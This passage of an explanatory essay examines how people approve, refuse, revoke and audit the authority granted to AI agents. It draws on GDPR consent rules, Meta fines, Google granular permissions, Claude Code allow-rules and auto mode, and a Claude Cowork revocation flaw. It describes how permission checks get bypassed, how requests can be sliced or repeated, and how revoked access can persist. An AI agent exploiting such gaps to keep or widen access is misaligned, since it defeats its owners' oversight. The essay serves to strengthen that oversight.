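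A company with a longer list can keep each person's share small. A security reviewer could settle the minor items, an administrator the medium ones, and the board only the few that could do serious damage. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents and training them to recognise their own fatigue. They also point out that a user must supervise an agent while trying to get her own work done with it. The department that wants the system has the same conflict, so someone outside it should answer the questions about the largest powers.

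### One unwanted item among 6 questions and among 60

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much a shorter form could help. Suppose a form contains one item that owners would refuse if they thought about it, and that they are as likely to refuse it as the testers were to refuse the dangerous command. On a form with six questions, 17 owners out of 100 would refuse the item. On a form with sixty questions, a requester who controls the order can put it among the last ten, where 5 out of 100 would refuse it.

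If the item could be anywhere among the sixty, the result depends on how attention declines. If the refusal rate falls steadily from 17 to 5 percent over the first 50 questions, it averages about 10 percent across all sixty, and 90 owners fail to refuse the item. The short form does better in every case, but at these rates most people who use it still fail to refuse the item. A shorter form therefore also needs plain wording and refusal as the default.

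These rates may be far too low for authority grants. In other tests, people refused unwanted requests much more often:

| Test | Unwanted requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action decided separately | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

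This may be because people look harder when a large share of the requests deserve a refusal, but the tasks, participants and wording also differed, so we can't tell from the table. The shop's form is more like the later rows, because the owner would refuse most of its questions and reads them in plain language before any work starts. If owners refused as often as the people in the last row, about 24 in 100 would let the unwanted item through, instead of 83.

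The rates could also be too high. Anthropic's testers saw a command that was clearly dangerous, while a rider can look like a sensible convenience. For example, permission to accept a supplier's terms sounds harmless, but it could lead to weekly deliveries that nobody at the shop ordered. None of these studies tested a form like the shop owner's, so a developer that adopts one should test it by adding an item that no customer could want, making sure that accepting it has no effect, and counting how many people refuse it.

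## Keeping the decisions separate afterwards

Suppose the shop owner approves overnight orders of up to $500 a night and refuses everything else on the form. The developer could then withhold restocking, or ask for the refused powers again next month. The owner could undo her own answers by clicking "always allow" on a busy evening, and a power she approved could stay in force long after she stops needing it.

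### When a refusal costs the approver the benefit

If a "no" to any one of the six questions on the form switches off restocking, the questions are still the original bundle. US securities rules allow a company to make a merger conditional on an item that shareholders vote on separately, as long as it discloses the condition, but European data protection law is stricter about such conditions.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given. Article 7(4) requires anyone judging this to take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service conditional on consent to data processing the service did not need. The law's preamble presumes that such consent is not free unless the company proves otherwise.

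European regulators illustrate the rule with a photo-editing app that works only if users turn on location tracking and accept behavioural advertising. Editing a photo requires neither, so the users' consent is not freely given. Consent may also be invalid when refusing only raises the price, as when a bank charges customers more because they won't let other firms use their payment details for marketing.

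The rule does not apply to data that the service needs, such as a delivery address for an online order. This exception is the legal counterpart of technical dependence. For such data, the company can rely on its contract with the customer and shouldn't ask for consent.

Regulators also expect a separate consent for each purpose. A retailer can't use one question to get permission both to email its customers and to pass their details to other companies in its group. One question can cover all the processing that serves a single purpose, so a company has an incentive to describe its purpose broadly, just as the drafter of a ballot measure does with its subject.

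A company may offer two versions of its service, one with the extra data use and one without, if the two are genuinely equivalent. It may not count a competitor's service as the alternative, because users' freedom to refuse the item would then depend on what another company chose to sell. A competitor's product can still be good evidence that the item is unnecessary.

The GDPR covers only personal data, so it would not stop a developer from insisting on an uncapped credential. A business that buys an agent could add a similar rule to the contract so that refusing an unnecessary item changes neither the service nor its price.

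### The dispute over "consent or pay"

Price has caused the most trouble in Europe. In November 2023, Meta began requiring EU users of Facebook and Instagram to either let it use their data for advertising or pay for an ad-free version, according to Swissinfo's *Consumidores UE alertan nuevo modelo de Meta «consiente o paga»* (2026).

Dutch, Norwegian and German regulators asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when such a choice could produce valid consent. The board's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent* (2024) covers only large online platforms. According to the passage Ginn quotes in *EDPB Adopts Opinion on the Validity of the “Consent or Pay” Model*, in most cases these platforms can't get valid consent by offering only a choice between behavioural advertising and a fee. The board wanted them to add an option with little or no data sharing. Its opinion isn't binding, but heise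 expected the national authorities on the board to follow it.

The European Commission found in April 2025 that Meta's two-way choice was illegal because users could not choose an equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta then promised to offer less personalised ads, based on less data, from January 2026. The Commission accepted that this fitted the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms, and planned to collect evidence on how many users chose the new option, according to reporter.gr's *Meta*. But the European consumer organisation BEUC concluded in March 2026 that the new model still broke EU law, partly because the layout and wording steered people towards full personalisation. Adding a third option may therefore achieve little if the requester also designs the screen.

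Companies have objected to the EDPB's position. IAPP reports that Nathalie Laneret of the advertising firm Criteo asked whether the board was inventing a category of large platform that existing laws did not contain. Contentpass (2025), which sells "consent or pay" systems, complained that smaller publishers in many countries still did not know which rules applied to them.

A case now before the EU's highest court concerns Facebook's 2015 claim that it "is and remains free". In November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the court, proposed that the court treat personal data, together with consent to their commercial use, as a form of payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) summarises her reasoning that the data have economic value because they bring in the advertising revenue that finances the service.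 The judges may decide differently.

Her argument could support either side of the dispute over fees. If consent is a payment, a company that loses revenue when people refuse has some reason to charge them money instead. But a high enough fee leaves them no real choice.

The size of the fee matters for AI grants too. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer earns $15 a month in commissions from suppliers that the agent adds, while the owner estimates that letting the agent add suppliers costs her $90 a month. If the developer charged $15 a month for refusing this power, the fee would replace the lost commissions and the owner would pay it. If the fee were $100, she would save $10 a month by granting the power, even though it is worth only $15 to the developer. Approvers should ask how much a refusal costs the requester, and treat any larger charge as a way of withholding the benefit.

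### Products that work with partial approval

Some developers withhold a benefit unintentionally because they never built the product to work with partial approval. Google faces this problem with apps that connect to its users' accounts. If an app asks for access to both email and a calendar, the user can tick one box and leave the other empty.

Google's *How to handle granular permissions* says that an app should check which permissions the user granted and disable only the features that depend on the others. The app may ask again only after the user has clearly shown that she wants to use one of those features. Google's examples of faulty code check whether the user refused every permission and, if she didn't, treat them all as granted. Google also requires that partial consent work in Apps Script, its tool for writing scripts that automate its office software.

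Google advises developers to write down every way a user might answer and decide how the app should behave in each case. The purchasing agent's form has six questions, one of which splits into three, so the user gives eight yes-or-no answers, which can combine in 256 ways. The developer can keep this manageable by tying each power to one feature, so that refusing the power doesn't affect the other features.

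There are exceptions. Users accept or refuse an app's basic sign-in details (name, email address and profile photo) together. An app that asks for a single permission and no sign-in details shows no tick box, so the user accepts or refuses the whole request. The change also doesn't yet affect workplace apps that have access across a whole organisation or carry a "trusted" label, so an employee using one may never see the separate questions.

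Android users can grant an app access to their photos and later withdraw it in the settings, but one permission can cover several purposes. In November 2026 the Italian data protection authority fined Meta €805 million because its Facebook app had accessed photos and videos on Android phones without valid consent, according to Business Standard's *Italy fines Meta €805 million over unauthorised access to users' photos* (2026). This may have affected about 20 million people.

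Business Today's *Italy fines Meta $887 million* explains that Facebook had requested access to the photo gallery through a single Android permission that served several functions. One of them, on by default, suggested photos from the user's phone for new posts. Before granting the permission, users saw only an invitation to "enable other functions", according to Libero's *Facebook accedeva alle foto degli utenti*. The authority relied on Italy's version of the EU's ePrivacy rules, which require free and informed consent before a company reads data on someone's phone, whether or not harm results.

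Meta must, within 60 days, ask for separate consent and keep the feature off by default, even for people who had already granted general access to their gallery. It plans to appeal, and says the feature works only after users give permission, which they can change at any time.

The case shows why an item should name a purpose as well as a resource. The shop owner lets the purchasing agent read her stock records so it can restock the shelves. Without a stated purpose, the developer could also use those records to tell suppliers how badly she needs a delivery.

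### Approvers who bundle for themselves

Approvers may recombine the decisions by granting broad standing permissions, even if the developer honours every refusal. For example, Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command (a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer) until August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most plans. Users can write an "allow-rule" that approves a whole group of these commands in advance.

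By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they receive. An agent that can run Python freely can write a short program to delete files or send them elsewhere, so a separate permission to delete adds little. If the 5 and 43 percent are both shares of all active users, as their total suggests, about 97 percent of the people with a rule had allowed practically anything.

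Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 62 percent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. These figures measure what users allowed, and agents may have used only a small part of it. A broad rule is also less risky on an isolated test machine than on one that holds a company's data.

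People write these rules because prompts interrupt their work. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Splitting authority into very small decisions can therefore lead people to grant far more than they would have in a few larger ones.

Auto mode limits the damage by suspending any allow-rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The rule applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode, and a user who has worked in auto mode for months may have forgotten that it exists.

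It would be safer to make such a rule narrower from the start. Trojanowski, in *User Consent Best Practices in the Age of AI Agents*, describes a consent form on which the user limits the transaction size and how long the agent keeps its access. Trojanowski's employer, Curity, sells software for managing such access, so it has an interest in the advice, but ConLeash's small user study gives some support to part of it.

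### Refused items that come back

An approval usually stays in force, but a refusal may last only until the next request. After the Senate removed the AI moratorium, supporters of federal preemption tried one bill after another, and a software developer can repeat a request much more easily than they could.

Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 75.8 percent of unsafe requests when the consequence was written on the screen. If the shop owner refused an unwanted power at that rate, and her answers were independent, a developer who asked four times would get it about two times in three. Real answers are not independent, because an owner with a firm objection will refuse every time. But if an owner is unsure or distracted, a single mistaken approval is enough to grant the power.

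Repeated requests can also come from the agent. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This makes sense when auto mode's classifier is wrong, but it also leaves the agent's next risky action to a person who may be less careful than the classifier.

One remedy is a waiting period after a refusal. The requester could not ask for the same power or a broader one for, say, 90 days, unless the approver reopened the question herself. Google's rule sets no fixed period, but an app must wait until the user tries to use the feature. The European Commission and the EDPB have drafted guidelines for the largest platforms that would restrict repeated consent requests, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*. Support for a waiting period comes more from reasoning than from trials, and the right length probably depends on how quickly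 the approver's needs change.

A waiting period won't stop a requester from splitting a large increase into small requests. Suppose the developer asks to raise the owner's $500 nightly limit by 50% for the spring season, and later asks for another 50%. After five such increases the limit would be about $3,800, although no single request looked dramatic. As in Câmara and Eguia's model of slicing, the developer could attach each request to something the owner wants.

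To catch this, someone should keep a running record of all the authority the system holds. Each row would give a power's current scope, its purpose, who approved it and when it ends. The record should also list refused items by what they would have allowed, so that the developer can't request the right to add suppliers again under the name "smart sourcing". When a new request arrives, the approver would see the total authority the system would hold if she granted it. For the fifth increase, she would see $3,800 next to both the $500 she originally approved and last month's limit.

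People can also use the record to see when a harmless-looking item completes a dangerous combination, like the one the accounting firm's partners voted for. The draft European guidelines similarly require the largest platforms to get separate consent before combining a person's data from different services, including to train AI.

The approver should review the AI's total authority at set times and whenever a limit has doubled since the last review. She should be able to keep some powers and end others, because a "renew all" button would combine them into a single decision.

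### Permissions that outlive their purpose

A power worth granting in December may be useless by February, but many systems give the approver no good way to take it back. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two of the six allow changes only between sessions, which doesn't help someone whose agent has been running for days. Another two of the 21 learn rules from the user's choices during a task and give her no way to reverse those rules.

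Commercial agents did better overall, with one exception. When Michael and Roesner gave Claude Cowork permission to read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw it within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access when they reopened it, although an on-screen warning had suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, a user could end the access permanently only by uninstalling the app or through the computer's operating system, if it offered a way. They tested the product in May and June 2026, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

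A "revoke" button may also take effect later than the user expects. Many agents reach other services with a temporary credential called an access token, and use a refresh token to get new access tokens. Trojanowski points out that revoking consent cancels the refresh token, and ideally should cancel active access tokens too. If it doesn't, an owner who notices strange orders and revokes the agent's access may have to wait for the current token to expire. Before granting access, she should know how long that wait could be.

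Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the user must not be penalised for withdrawing. Regulators give the example of a lifestyle app that asks to read the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. If the app works less well after a user withdraws her consent, the consent was never valid, and the company must delete the movement data it collected. If she loses only personalised discounts and still gets the general ones, the consent was valid, because the personalised discounts were a permissible incentive.

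An expiry date protects people who never think to revoke a permission. Trojanowski recommends that an agent's permission last only for the current request or session, with longer periods for agents that work constantly in the background. Very short periods bring back the repeated prompts that lead people to approve everything. If the purchasing agent's permission expired every 60 days, its owner would get about six renewal notices a year, which she could reasonably read. If she ignores a notice, the permission should lapse.

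### A check for auditors

An auditor can ask four questions to check whether the answers stayed separate. The table uses invented results to show how this might work at the shop three months after the owner filled in her form.

| Question | How to check | Result at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Could the owner have refused each item? | Fill in a copy of the form several times, refusing a different item each time | Yes, and only the first refusal turns off restocking |
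| Did she refuse any? | Compare the saved form with the record of later requests | She refused five of the six questions, and the developer has not asked again |
| Did the benefit survive? | Compare actual nights with the replayed ones | The agent restocked fully on 81 of 90 nights, or 90 percent |
| Does the system's access match her answers? | Read the limits held by the card company, then try each refused action on a test copy | The card stops at $500, but it accepts a payment at noon |

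The shop passes the first three checks. The survival rate is the same as in the replays without new suppliers, so the developer does not seem to have made the service worse for an owner who said no. But the owner refused daytime payments, and the card still allows them. The agent may never have made one, so an auditor who read only the list of past orders could have missed the problem.

The auditor needs more than one form to answer the second question. Suppose careful approvers would refuse one item in 20. A form with six questions would have no refusals 74 percent of the time, so a single clean form is no cause for concern. Sixty answers would include no refusals less than 5 percent of the time, so an auditor who sees this should find out whether the requester asked for unusually little or people have stopped reading.

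For the fourth question, an auditor can easily copy Michael and Roesner's method. They revoked a permission, asked the agent to repeat a task that required it, and checked whether the agent failed and whether the menus showed the change. Their experience with Claude Cowork suggests that an auditor should also reopen old sessions. The auditor should repeat the test even after a successful block, because Claude's "Needs approval" setting triggered approval requests only some of the time.

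The auditor also needs records of what the system did with its access. In the Facebook case, neither users nor the Italian authority could verify which information from the photo galleries the company had used. Before receiving the grant, a requester should agree to keep such records, and someone outside its control should be able to read them.
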